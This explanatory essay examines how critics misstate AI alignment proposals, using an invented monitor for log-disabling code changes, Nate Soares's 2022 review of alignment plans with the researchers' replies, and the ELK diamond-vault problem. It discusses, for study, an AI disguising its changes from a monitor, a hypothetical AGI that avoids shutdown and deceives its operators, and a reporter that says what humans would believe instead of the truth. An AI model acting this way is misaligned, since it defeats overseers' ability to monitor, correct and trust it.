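# How simplified summaries distort criticism of alignment research proposals, and how critics can represent them accurately

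## What goes wrong when a critic restates a proposal

AI alignment researchers publish proposals for making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend, and other researchers criticise these proposals. A critic usually begins by restating the proposal in a few sentences, then objects to that restatement. If the restatement leaves out a condition or describes a cruder idea than the original, an objection can be correct about the restatement but not apply to the proposal itself.

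An alignment research proposal has four parts. The aim is the result the authors want. The mechanism is the process they expect to produce it. The assumptions are whatever has to be true for the mechanism to work, whether or not the authors list it. The scope is the range of systems and situations for which they claim the result.

Many proposals concern training by gradient descent, the standard way of building current AI models. A program scores the model's outputs on examples, calculates how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would alter the score, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to improve it. It repeats this many times. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour by hand, so they have to find out afterwards what the training produced.

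Here is an invented proposal. A software company uses an AI assistant to write code, and the assistant occasionally makes a change that switches off a security log, which engineers would search for traces of an intruder. A team proposes to train a second model, a monitor, that checks every change and alerts an engineer when one seems to disable a log. The team wants fewer such changes to reach the live system unnoticed. The mechanism is the monitor together with the engineer, who reads the alert and decides what to do. The team assumes that the assistant is not trying to disguise its changes, and it limits its claims to code in two programming languages. In a test with 1,000 planted changes, the monitor flagged 900.

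### Why critics summarise at all

Critics have to summarise a proposal because they can't reproduce the whole paper, and few readers would finish it if they did. Every summary leaves out most of the paper. The field is still better off with criticism, because without it a team can spend years on a plan whose flaw an outsider could have pointed out in an afternoon, and funders have little basis for choosing between plans.

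Most of those omissions do no harm. Whether one does depends on the objection that follows. A critic who thinks engineers ignore alerts can safely leave out which programming languages the monitor covers, but the same omission is misleading if the objection is that the monitor fails on a third language, because the team never said it would work there.

### Straw men and weak men

A straw man is a weaker or altered version of a view, which a critic attacks as if it were the view itself. In *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, Oswald and Lewiński (2014) separate what the critic is doing (refuting an opponent) from how the critic does it (misrepresenting the opponent's position). The methods they list include misquotation, selective quotation and taking words out of context.

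A critic can distort a proposal by changing a single verb. In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a paper on argumentation, Philo reports that many people want the American Philosophical Association to amend its system of job interviews, which is expensive, inconvenient and stressful. Sophia rejects the suggestion, saying that completely abandoning the system is hardly desirable. She may well be right about that, but she has replaced "amend" with "abandon", so her objection doesn't address what people suggested.

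Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, argued that a critic can commit the fallacy without distorting anybody's argument. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarizes their distinction between misrepresenting a particular argument and choosing a relatively weak opponent, which misrepresents the strength of the opposition as a whole. The second form is now usually called the weak man. The critic attacks the weakest view that someone on the other side actually holds, as if it represented the rest. For example, a critic could quote the most careless blog post about monitoring AI systems word for word and conclude that monitoring is hopeless. The quotation would be accurate, but the critic would be wrong to treat that post as representative of other arguments for monitoring.

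Simplifying a view in order to criticise it is not always a fallacy. *Don't Feed The Trolls* gives the example of a music teacher who tells a student that her intonation sounds like a tortured cat. This is a distortion, but it helps the student hear the problem. According to the paper, a straw man becomes fallacious when the arguer uses it to close the discussion too early and to make the opponent look incompetent. This account fits political quarrels well but research criticism less well, because a courteous critic who invites a reply can still talk a funder out of a workable plan by describing a different one. The critic may do this unintentionally, after reading the proposal in good faith and remembering it badly.

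Readers are poorly placed to notice when a summary misrepresents a proposal. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, point out that people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct representation, and people read summaries largely because they have not read the original. Oswald and Lewiński add a psychological reason, which they take from the argumentation scholar Sally Jackson. People tend to accept what others tell them unless something prompts suspicion, and they stop examining a claim once the effort seems greater than the issue is worth. A summary that makes a long technical paper sound foolish gives them a reason not to read the paper.

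### Charity, steelmen and the ideological Turing test

Critics often hear that they should be charitable. The principle of charity, which says to interpret speakers so that what they say comes out reasonable, began as a theory of meaning, not as advice about manners. Siantonas (2023) traces its history in a doctoral thesis. The philosopher N. L. Wilson, who named the principle in 1959, imagined a man called Charles who makes five statements about "Caesar". Four fit Julius Caesar, but the fifth, that Caesar was married to Boudica, fits somebody else. Wilson's rule is to take the name as referring to whichever individual makes the most of Charles's statements true, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and has made one mistake.

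W. V. O. Quine took up the idea in *Word and Object* (1960), where he imagined a linguist translating a wholly unknown language. If the translations have the speakers constantly contradicting themselves, the linguist should suspect the translations, because, as Quine put it, "One's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Donald Davidson went further and made charity a condition of understanding anyone. A listener can work out what a German speaker means by "Es regnet" by noticing that he says it when it is raining, but only if the listener assumes that he is usually right about the weather. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, defends a form of Wilson's principle and treats it as significantly different from Quine's and Davidson's.

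Quine's version applies most easily to research criticism. If a summary implies that a team of competent researchers missed something a newcomer would spot in a minute, the error is more likely to be in the summary than in the research. This is only a reason to go back and check, since competent researchers do sometimes miss obvious things.

Reading a proposal too charitably can also distort it. Siantonas recounts an example from the philosopher Richard Grandy. Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini, and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. That man isn't a philosopher, but there is a philosopher with a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. A listener determined to make Paul's sentence true would have to say that Paul was talking about the man in the garden. Grandy instead proposes attributing to speakers whatever the listener would have believed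 in their position, including any mistakes. Siantonas similarly concludes that a plausible principle of charity should interpret people as believing well rather than believing truly. A critic who silently corrects a proposal until it is true treats its authors as that listener treats Paul, and ends up discussing an idea they never had.

A critic who makes such a repair on purpose produces a steelman, a stronger version of the argument than its author gave. Word Spy's *steel man* entry cites a 2011 post from LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers write, that contrasts the steelman with the straw man and describes it as harder to defeat than the position originally stated. Alignment researchers disagree about whether critics should build steelmen, but an objection to a steelman can fail to apply to the actual proposal, just as an objection to a straw man can. The essayist Paul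 Graham accepts that a critic may have good reason to argue against something slightly different from what an author wrote if the author seems to have missed the central issue, but he asks the critic to say that they are doing this.

The ideological Turing test (ITT) sets a standard for restating a view. To pass, a person must state the view so well that its holders cannot tell the statement from one of their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in a 2011 post for Econlib, adapting Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. Caplan was answering the economist Paul Krugman, who had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. To test this claim, Caplan suggested putting a libertarian such as himself in a chat room with five liberals who have doctorates in social science. Liberal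 readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would take the same test among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as the judges. Caplan added that the comparison should be between people in the same field, since an economist's failure to explain a philosopher's views proves little.

Caplan's test measures how well a person understands a view, not how good their objections to it are. Someone could describe the monitor well enough to pass the test with its own designers as judges, and still raise a weak objection. A critic who would fail the test badly may still have noticed a real problem.

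### Five ways a summary changes a proposal

General guides to argument describe the distortions broadly. In the University of Arizona's *Straw Man Arguments*, one speaker calls for some environmental regulations on business, and another replies as if the first wanted to shut down all business. A summary of an alignment research proposal can get more wrong, because these proposals have conditions, measured results and technical mechanisms. The table shows five common changes, using the invented monitor as the example.

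| What the critic does | What the team proposed | What the critic writes |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a condition | The monitor flags most log-disabling changes if the assistant is not disguising them. | The monitor flags most log-disabling changes. |
| Turns "helps with" into "solves" | The monitor helps engineers notice log-disabling changes. | The monitor makes AI-written code safe. |
| Turns a probability into a certainty | The monitor flagged 900 of 1,000 planted changes. | The monitor will flag any change that disables a log. |
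| Takes a side feature for the main one | The monitor alerts an engineer, and a dashboard counts the week's alerts. | The team wants to make AI safe with a dashboard. |
| Assimilates the idea to a familiar one | The monitor has learned from examples to judge what a change would do. | The team has reinvented the virus scanner. |

Restating a probability as a certainty makes a critic's work easiest. One missed change refutes the claim that the monitor flags everything, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that the monitor flags nine in ten. Changing "helps with" to "solves" similarly exaggerates the proposal's aim, so every problem the monitor doesn't address, from ordinary bugs to stolen passwords, looks like a failure of the plan.

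A critic can drop a hedge even when writing about fair representation. In a comment on Caplan's post, a reader named Ben complained that Caplan had started his quotation from Krugman too late, cutting the words "In my experience with these things". Ben thought Krugman was reporting an impression of some conservatives, and that the shortened quotation made it a claim about all of them.

The virus scanner comparison is an example of rounding, which means replacing a researcher's view with a similar one that is simpler or more familiar. Rounding saves effort because readers already know what a virus scanner is, but it also leads them to apply the usual objections to virus scanners. One is that a traditional scanner compares files with a list of known threats, which goes out of date. That objection doesn't apply to the monitor, which has no list. The monitor may have a related weakness if coding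 habits drift away from the examples the team trained it on, but a critic would have to argue that separately, with evidence about the monitor.

Leaving an assumption out of a summary can hurt the critic as well as the team. The most questionable part of the proposal is probably its assumption that the assistant is not disguising its changes. A critic who omits it may falsely accuse the team of forgetting about disguise, and loses the chance to ask whether the assumption is sensible.

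### Whether an objection carries over

An objection based on an inaccurate summary may still apply to the original proposal. To find out, a critic can identify which claim in the summary the objection attacks and then check the proposal for it. The objection can apply only if the proposal states that claim or depends on it without stating it.

Suppose a critic writes, "The team says that its monitor will make AI-written code safe by catching every change that disables a log." This sentence presents a partial aid as a solution and a 90 per cent detection rate as a certainty. The critic then raises two objections.

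One objection is that no detector catches everything, and that a single missed change is enough to hide an intruder. This is an objection to the claim that the monitor catches every change, which the team never made. The team itself reported 100 misses, and the plan does not depend on catching every change, since the other 900 would still come to an engineer's attention. The team offered only a reduction, so a company that could not tolerate even one missed change would have good reason to want something more than the monitor.

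The critic's other objection is that engineers who receive too many alerts start approving changes without reading them. This challenges the assumption that a change is effectively stopped once the monitor catches it. The team may never have written that assumption down, but its plan depends on something very close to it, because the monitor only sends an alert and the engineer has to stop the change. The objection therefore applies to the actual proposal despite the errors in the summary.

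An objection that carries over may still be weak. Its strength here depends on how many alerts there are. Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 changes a week, 10 of which disable a log, and the monitor catches 9 of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless changes. Engineers would then read about 200 false alarms a week along with the 9 real alerts, so only about one alert in 23 would be real, and the critic would have a serious point. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one harmless change in a thousand, there would be about 19 alerts a week, nearly half of them real, and the worry would mostly go away. A critic who had looked up the false alarm rate could have said which situation the team was in.

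The condition about disguise shows why the exact wording of an objection matters. "The team has forgotten that an AI system might hide what it is doing" does not apply to the original proposal, because the team stated its assumption. A critic can still object that "Capable assistants will hide what they are doing, so the monitor will fail when the company most needs it," because the plan depends on the assumption this challenges. The team might answer that its claims cover only today's assistant, but that would limit both the objection and what anyone could expect of the monitor later.

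By this point the two sides may have found a crux, a claim that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Whether engineers read their alerts could be a crux, but whether the monitor catches every change can't be, since the team and the critic both know that it doesn't. If the team would drop the plan on learning that engineers ignore their alerts, and the critic would withdraw the objection on learning that they read them, then watching engineers work for a few weeks would settle more than another exchange about what the team meant.

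## Nate Soares's 2022 review of alignment plans and the authors' corrections

In July 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published a post reviewing about a dozen alignment plans. He asked whether each plan copes with an event he calls the sharp left turn, and concluded that nearly all of them avoid the central problem. He summarised most of the plans in a paragraph or two each. Several of the researchers replied in the comments, so readers can compare his summaries with the researchers' own accounts of their views.

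### The sharp left turn

Soares had set out the idea earlier that year in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects some team eventually to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose abilities extend far beyond the situations covered in its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, and it would probably not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without natural selection for skill at rocket engineering. He predicts that the system's alignment will turn out to be shallow at the same moment, so the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not carry over to the new situations.

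Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, a measure biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they could not reason about genetic fitness. Humans can, but understanding the theory did not make them start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

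To show what this might look like in AI, Soares imagines a company called OpenMind, which trains its systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue goals that the operators describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and they refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. They answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, and the staff decide that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the turn. Its training against wishful thinking, such as convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, still works, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and it starts to avoid being switched off and to deceive the operators when useful.

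Soares explains the difference by saying that many kinds of training lead a system towards good reasoning, but nothing similar leads it towards good goals. Many different tasks teach the same reasoning skills, just as counting apples and counting coins both teach arithmetic, so an improving system tends to learn those skills wherever it starts. He calls this an attractor well. The skills are useful for almost any goal, so learning them doesn't determine which goal the system has. They also work against the developers' restraints, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on.

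Soares wrote that many people misread him too, believing he is pessimistic because he considers alignment an extraordinarily difficult technical problem. He called this "flatly false" and one of his least favourite misconceptions of his views. He thinks alignment is a normal scientific problem of a kind that humanity has solved before, although researchers will probably have to solve it before they have had much time to work with AGIs. He is pessimistic because he believes almost nobody is working on the hard part. He also denied that the sharp left turn requires an AI to rewrite itself into something cleverer, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

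### A dozen plans and one question

To deal with this problem, a plan would have to keep a system aligned through the turn or align it afterwards. In his July 2022 post *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares looked for plans that did either. Most of the post is short dialogues in which an "imaginary" researcher describes a plan and Soares replies. He acknowledged that these were rough, introducing one speaker as "possibly-mischaracterized-by-Nate" and another as "fairly straw".

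Near the top of the review, Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals in important ways, or rounding them to "stupider versions of themselves", and he apologised to anyone he had misrepresented. He also praised everybody whose plan he discussed and said that other problems are worth working on, because he thinks surviving the "sharp left turn" is necessary but not sufficient for success.

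Soares explains in the footnotes why the dialogues are so rough. He had shown a few to the people concerned, but this delayed the post and he had other posts waiting, so he skipped the check for most of the rest. He made an exception for Stuart Armstrong, whose views he could not work out from published writing. Armstrong and a colleague asked him to replace his paraphrase with their own words, and he did. Soares wrote that with more time he would have liked to revise every dialogue with its subject until he could pass everyone's ideological Turing test. The delay over Armstrong's section persuaded him that this was not worth it, and he hoped commenters would correct his mistakes.

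A blanket warning like this is honest, but it doesn't help readers much, because they learn only that some of the dialogues are probably wrong, not which ones. Soares's narrow question protects him better, because if a plan contains nothing about the sharp left turn, he can get many other details wrong and still classify it correctly.

Another footnote gives Soares's tally. Interpretability, which appears in it twice, is the study of what goes on inside an AI model.

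| Soares's verdict | Approaches |
|---|---|
| Attacks a part of the central problem | About three approaches that MIRI supports |
| Could help with it, if the research succeeds far beyond his expectations | Natural abstractions, and perhaps a very ambitious kind of interpretability |
| Mostly does not help with it, but might make AI a little safer | Concept extrapolation; current interpretability |
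| Assumes it away or hopes to avoid facing it | Truthful AI; eliciting latent knowledge; AI services; the approaches of Evan Hubinger, Vivek Hebbar and Andrew Critch; the shared approach of Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah; "superbabies"; the idea that an AI need only land somewhere near human values |

Soares gave his best verdict only to work that his own institute, MIRI, supports, which looks suspicious. He said this was no coincidence, because MIRI funds or offers to fund nearly everyone whose work he thinks would help. He also considered that work's progress too slow to improve humanity's chances by much, and mentioned that he had tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed.

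### Truthful AI

Soares imagines a conversation with a "possibly-mischaracterized" Owen Cotton-Barratt, a co-author of a paper on making AI systems truthful. The imaginary Cotton-Barratt suggests training AGIs to tell the truth, so that people could ask them whether they are planning to deceive anyone and how to fix it. Soares replies that this leaves out how to make an AGI truthful and how to keep it truthful after the "sharp left turn".

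Soares compares making an AI truthful with building one that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He considers the second task easier because diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice, while truthfulness depends on what the operators believe, what an AI may honestly leave out, and which ways of translating its ideas into human ones amount to manipulation. Soares thinks nobody knows how to build even the diamond-maker, because it too would end up pursuing some other goal after the "sharp left turn". So in his view, a proposal to make AI truthful restates the problem in a harder form.

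The main author of the paper's alignment appendix replied that the paper was never a plan for tackling the central problems. The author said it was partly about truthfulness as a goal for AI governance, and was also meant to interest people who would not otherwise work on alignment in a problem that overlaps with it. The appendix had warned that work on truthfulness would run into many of the difficulties alignment researchers had already identified. Another co-author, commenting on the EA Forum copy of Soares's post, called the idea of using a fully truthful AI to help with alignment "more a hypothetical sideshow than a real plan".

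Soares had therefore mistaken a secondary feature of the paper for its main one, and so misdescribed its aim. His mistake is partly excusable because the appendix states that truthfulness at scale would be significant progress on alignment and "might provide a solution outright", which a hurried reader could easily remember as a plan. But that sentence is about what might follow from achieving truthfulness, while Soares was asking how to achieve it.

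On that question the authors agree with him. His objection describes what the paper lacks, but it isn't a valid criticism of the paper, because the authors had not offered to supply it. The co-author on the EA Forum made almost the same distinction, writing that Soares could berate them for choosing not to work on the hard part but that they did not accept "the charge of missing the point". They could not yet see the hard part clearly, and they feared that if they tried too early, they would later think their work had missed it completely. They preferred to work on related questions and come back to it periodically. Soares might have had a good answer to that reasoning, but the imaginary Cotton-Barratt in his review never raises it.

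The appendix author suspected that some of the other dialogues had the same fault, and gave Evan Hubinger's as an example. In that dialogue, which Soares based on a recent conversation, an imaginary Hubinger says that researchers only need to find a training method that produces capable and aligned systems, and then make it public. Soares answers that this plan assumes a solution to the hard problem and adds two further steps. The appendix author thought that Hubinger had been discussing how to get a solution adopted once one exists, and recommended that Soares criticise Hubinger's published list of proposals for building aligned AGI instead.

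Soares admitted that he might not understand Hubinger and that he had trouble finding plans in Hubinger's writing. Still, if the appendix author is right, the dialogue comes close to a weak man. Hubinger may well have said what Soares remembered, but a remark in conversation is a poor substitute for his published proposals. Readers can't tell from the dialogue whether Soares's objection applies to any of those proposals.

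### What Wentworth and Armstrong were working on

John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda starts from the guess that different minds will tend to form the same concepts. It was one of the few approaches that Soares thought was aimed at the actual problem. In Soares's imagined dialogue, Wentworth admits that he now spends most of his time on a descriptive account of human values and only dabbles in the promising work, and Soares responds with a crying face.

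Wentworth replied that this was wrong. He said that the account of human values had come up once, in a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and that he had never spent much time on it. He was mostly studying how thinking systems come to represent abstractions, and how those representations correspond to structures in the world. He said this work looks like a much more ambitious version of interpretability.

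This is another case of mistaking a side feature for the main one, this time in how Wentworth spent his working week rather than in the contents of a paper. Wentworth was doing the useful work, so the complaint that he had drifted away from it doesn't hold. The correction doesn't address Soares's doubts about whether that work will succeed. The mistake also affected Soares's tally, where he says that "no one is currently spending much time" on natural abstractions. Someone deciding where to send money or students might have acted on that.

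Stuart Armstrong's section should have been the least likely to misrepresent him, since it used real quotations and he had seen it before publication. He still began his reply by apologising for having failed, once again, to communicate what his team was doing. He objected to the phrase "Get the AI to ask for labels on ambiguous data" because, he said, having the AI ask was a minor part of their methods that he had repeatedly tried to play down.

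Armstrong's agenda, concept extrapolation, is about what an AI should do when its training doesn't settle what its developers wanted. His team wanted the AI to generate several ways of extending its training data about rewards to new situations, then select among them. It could select cautiously, ask humans and work out what their answers would become on reflection, or discard some candidates on formal grounds. Armstrong stressed that every selection method would fail if humans could not survive any of the candidates, so his team was concentrating on generating better ones. He called its results on HappyFaces, an image-classification test, simplistic and said they were, depressingly, apparently the best in the world.

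Soares writes in a footnote that having an AI ask for clarification is helpful but far from enough for an autonomous AGI. This objection concerns the minor part of Armstrong's plan, and Armstrong could accept it without changing the plan. He doesn't answer the larger question in his reply, which is whether an AI that extends its goals sensibly in today's tests would still do so after a sharp left turn. A sympathetic commenter, who thought the broader project was a real attempt on the problem, couldn't quite see how the whole story fit together and didn't think the image work addressed his most pressing questions. Soares's low ranking of the agenda may therefore be fair, but the plan's use of clarifying questions is not a good reason for it.

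### Eric Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler did not answer Soares in these comments, but another commenter objected strongly on his behalf. The imaginary Drexler says that a single AI that does everything could be dangerous, so good engineers should split AI into separate services. Each service would help with one part of a problem and have no goals of its own about the future. The services and the humans using them would then do whatever is needed to get the world through the period of greatest danger.

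Soares thinks that either the separate services lack the heart of intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He calls the plan an attempt to avoid the hard problem. While reading a draft, his colleague Rob Bensinger asked why Wentworth's work counted as attacking the problem and Drexler's idea of a special language for AI systems did not. Soares answered that Wentworth was trying to understand the concepts of a mind that had already taken the turn, while Drexler hoped people would never have to use such a mind. He expected somebody else's unrestricted system to end the world before the humans and their services could save it.

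The commenter wrote that "ongoing strawmanning and misrepresentation" of Drexler's ideas would be among the top guesses for how MIRI might have harmed the field while meaning well. In the commenter's version of those ideas, modularity is a general principle of intelligent systems, not just a good engineering habit. Dividing a system into modules lets people watch what passes between them. For example, three people plotting together are easier to monitor if they can communicate only through a chat channel that others can read. Separate services would handle research, security and the translation of concepts, so engineers would not have to solve every hard problem inside one system. The plan would also need a security layer to stop anyone from even trying to build a system that could take over the world.

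If the commenter is right, Soares reduced Drexler's view to the familiar advice to keep AI tools narrow and left out most of the mechanism. Unlike the other corrections, this one comes from a third party, who may have added ideas that Drexler would not recognise. The commenter also admitted to giving little justification for it.

The dilemma also applies to the fuller version, because someone still has to show that a group of limited services can be powerful enough without any one of them becoming dangerous. Modularity might make this possible, but nobody in the exchange shows that it does. Soares's point about unrestricted systems built by other people is slightly weaker against the fuller version, because the security layer is meant to prevent them. He could still doubt that the layer would work, and he probably would have said so.

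### Ngo and Shah: "worried" or "confident"

Soares represented both Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah with a single speaker, the "fairly straw" one. This speaker calls Soares "characteristically overconfident" about the sharp left turn. The speaker argues that natural selection never tried to make humans care about genetic fitness, so a little cleverness in training might fix the problem, and if not, some unexpected idea could. The speaker concludes, "So I don't see why you're worried." When Soares asks for a specific idea, the speaker suggests training the AI while staying aware that it may learn the wrong goals, and hoping for the best.

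Ngo and Shah both rejected the word "worried". Ngo said that he did see why Soares was worried, and was worried himself for the same reasons, but did not see why Soares was so confident. He gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20 per cent, and had recently written a similar post about research directions he expected to fail if alignment turns out to be hard. Shah changed the line to say that he did not see why Soares thought it "very likely" that the turn would cause failures nobody could notice and fix in time, and added that he was worried too.

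Here Soares presented doubt about a probability as a lack of concern. Someone who isn't worried about a sharp left turn has no reason to prepare for one, but a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that could kill everyone would justify a great deal of work. Ngo did want more people to focus on scenarios where the problem is hard.

The imaginary plan also left out how the real one was meant to work. When asked for one sentence, Shah said he would make oversight of an AI's training as powerful as possible, so that it detects problems in both what the system does and how it reasons. This is much more than hoping for the best. However, he said the dialogue described well why he found the evolution analogy unconvincing, so the straw version was partly accurate.

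Soares's main objection is that the plan does not even begin to engage with a turn in which capabilities fall into an attractor and alignment does not. This objection still applies in full after the corrections. Shah replied, "Yup, agreed." He said he does not usually focus on that problem because he thinks the turn is unlikely and wants to solve alignment in the worlds he does expect. He also clarified that he was not arguing that people should ignore the turn because they would be doomed if it came.

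A fairer dialogue would not have changed Soares's classification of Shah's plan, but it would have weakened the suggestion that Shah was assuming the problem away, because Shah had considered a sharp left turn and judged it improbable. How much the plan's lack of an answer counts against it depends on how likely such a turn is. If Ngo's estimate of 20 per cent is about right, a plan that is useless after a sharp left turn could still help in up to four cases out of five. The same plan is close to worthless for somebody who shares Soares's confidence that the turn will happen.

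Shah agreed only on the assumption, granted for the sake of argument, that there is roughly one natural structure for highly capable minds. If there are many and the dangerous one is only the default, he thought stronger oversight might change which one training produces. His disagreement with Soares therefore depends on at least two questions: how likely the turn is, and how far developers can influence the kind of mind that results.

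### Whether the turn is likely

Soares had not tried very hard to persuade people who doubted the hard problem. In his earlier post he reported three replies to the evolution analogy: that natural selection did not optimise intelligently, that humans may not be so far above the evolutionary trend, and that the real advance may have been culture, which could not give AI the same advantage over a world that already has it. Soares declined to argue further, and remarked only that people who don't believe in the hard problem are certain not to work on it. This is true, but it would not persuade Shah, who had asked for reasons to believe in the problem and said he was finding them hard to understand.

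Other commenters attacked the analogy directly. Quintin Pope argued that how individual people acquire values is a better guide to AI than how evolution shaped the species. Evolution set up people's learning processes and sense of reward, and their values then grew out of their experiences. There are also billions of people to learn from, whereas the human species evolved only once. Pope thought that someone who loves dogs would be very unlikely to wipe them out after gaining enormous power, which suggests that values can survive a jump in ability.

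A reader replied that misalignment is also common in individual lives. People who grow up among trustworthy neighbours are easily exploited in less trustworthy communities, and a gay man in a hostile community may pretend to be straight until he has the power to leave. The second case resembles Soares's fear that an AI might behave well only while its developers have control.

The commenters also disagreed about where an AI's new abilities would come from. The imaginary Vivek Hebbar argues that if developers had a perfect measure of what they wanted, each training step would make a system slightly more capable and slightly better aligned. Soares answers that many of the gains will come from outside training, much as modern humans owe most of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than genes. One commenter pointed out that this belief makes the problem much harder, because it assumes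 that gradient descent will at some point stop being the main source of new abilities. Another thought the human case might be a quirk of biology, since animals can pass on very little of what they learn through their genes, and saw no clear equivalent in current language models.

Paul Christiano, who developed the plan for eliciting latent knowledge, had a more basic complaint. He thought the idea of a sharp left turn was too vague to use. He would have taken it more seriously if researchers had examined many plausible plans and seen them fail in the same way. As far as he could see, existing plans failed for simpler reasons, and he knew of none that had overcome those problems and then failed because of a sharp left turn.

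Soares still makes the evolutionary argument, which he and Yudkowsky brought to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The more capable systems of 2025 and 2026 don't settle the dispute, partly because Soares had already said he expected AI systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, so their good answers to moral questions would not count against him. He said a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain thresholds without a turn, but he could not say which thresholds and only hoped to recognise them. He admitted this was inconvenient, since people who doubted him would probably go on doubting until it was too late. A sceptic can fairly add that Soares would find it just as hard to discover that he was wrong.

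### Imaginary opponents or published text

One commenter preferred the post to no post at all, but would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases instead of the researchers' own words. The commenter did not ask critics to pass an ideological Turing test. A critic can have the wrong idea of an author and still reason carefully about what the author published. But without quotations, readers can't tell whether the critic is attacking a stereotype.

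Other readers admired the post. One said that Soares had tried seriously to engage with many other people's research, which was rare in the field, and wanted to see more of it. Another, who picked the post out for wider attention, worried about a field in which everyone politely leaves everyone else alone, so many people waste their time. They were glad that Soares had gone ahead before he was confident of passing anybody's test. Even the truthful AI co-author who rejected part of the criticism called it "super healthy" for Soares to complain that people were missing the central problems.

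The demand for quotations is a good one, but it would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. Hubinger's proposals and the sentence that corrects the truthful AI dialogue were already in print, so Soares could have found them without writing to anyone. Quoting Wentworth would not have shown Soares how Wentworth was spending his time, but sending him a short message would have. Armstrong had quotations and a chance to check the section, and still felt misunderstood.

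Leaving the corrections to the comments took less effort, and it worked, within limits, with Ngo, Shah and Wentworth. This approach depends on the right people commenting, and it helps only readers who read the comments. The tally in the EA Forum copy of Soares's post still shows almost nobody working on natural abstractions.

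## Eliciting latent knowledge: whether the objection survived the correction

Soares placed eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) among the plans that either assume away the hard part of alignment or hope to avoid it. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published the problem in December 2021. Christiano answered Soares's objections one at a time in a long comment, and ARC's original report is detailed enough to check both accounts against it.

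### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owners can't operate it themselves, so they build an AI system to do it. The system's predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate how good some of these predicted videos look, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video the second model rates highly.

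The video can look fine even if the diamond is gone. Some sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the owners couldn't tell because the actions are too complicated to follow. But the predictor must contain information about what happened in some form, or it could not predict what a tampered camera shows. The authors call this latent knowledge. They did not want to rely on extra cameras, which a clever enough plan might also defeat, and they disliked having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

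The owners would rather ask the system, so they add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people can judge. A weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is easy to see, and people label what happened. The owners hope that the reporter will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

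This might produce a reporter called the direct translator, which converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. But it might instead produce the human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Both answer every easy case correctly, so their training scores are identical. If a thief leaves a perfect fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is safe. If the people labelling the examples make mistakes, the simulator scores higher in training because it reproduces the mistakes.

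*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes the difference precise by supposing that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables and probabilities in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The simulator uses only the video and the actions, and fills in the human's variables as a human would.

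### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a reliable training method by playing a game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker describes a case where it would produce a bad reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely, but the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong, and the model must understand the question and have the information to answer it correctly.

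For example, the builder might ask a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose a human could find a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, and an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, so training should favour the translator. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough human, one who checks all hundred flaws. It would score perfectly in training but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

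The table shows how some later rounds went.

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding before they label examples. | Gradient descent may acquire some knowledge more cheaply than science can, so the predictor could stay ahead. |
| Penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. | If the predictor is large enough, translating it may be more complicated than imitating a human. |
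| Penalise slow reporters, since the translator can reuse the predictor's work. | The human reasoning needed in training may be easy enough for the simulator to be faster. |
| Penalise reporters that wait for the finished video before answering. | A reporter can answer early once it is clear that a human will be fooled. |

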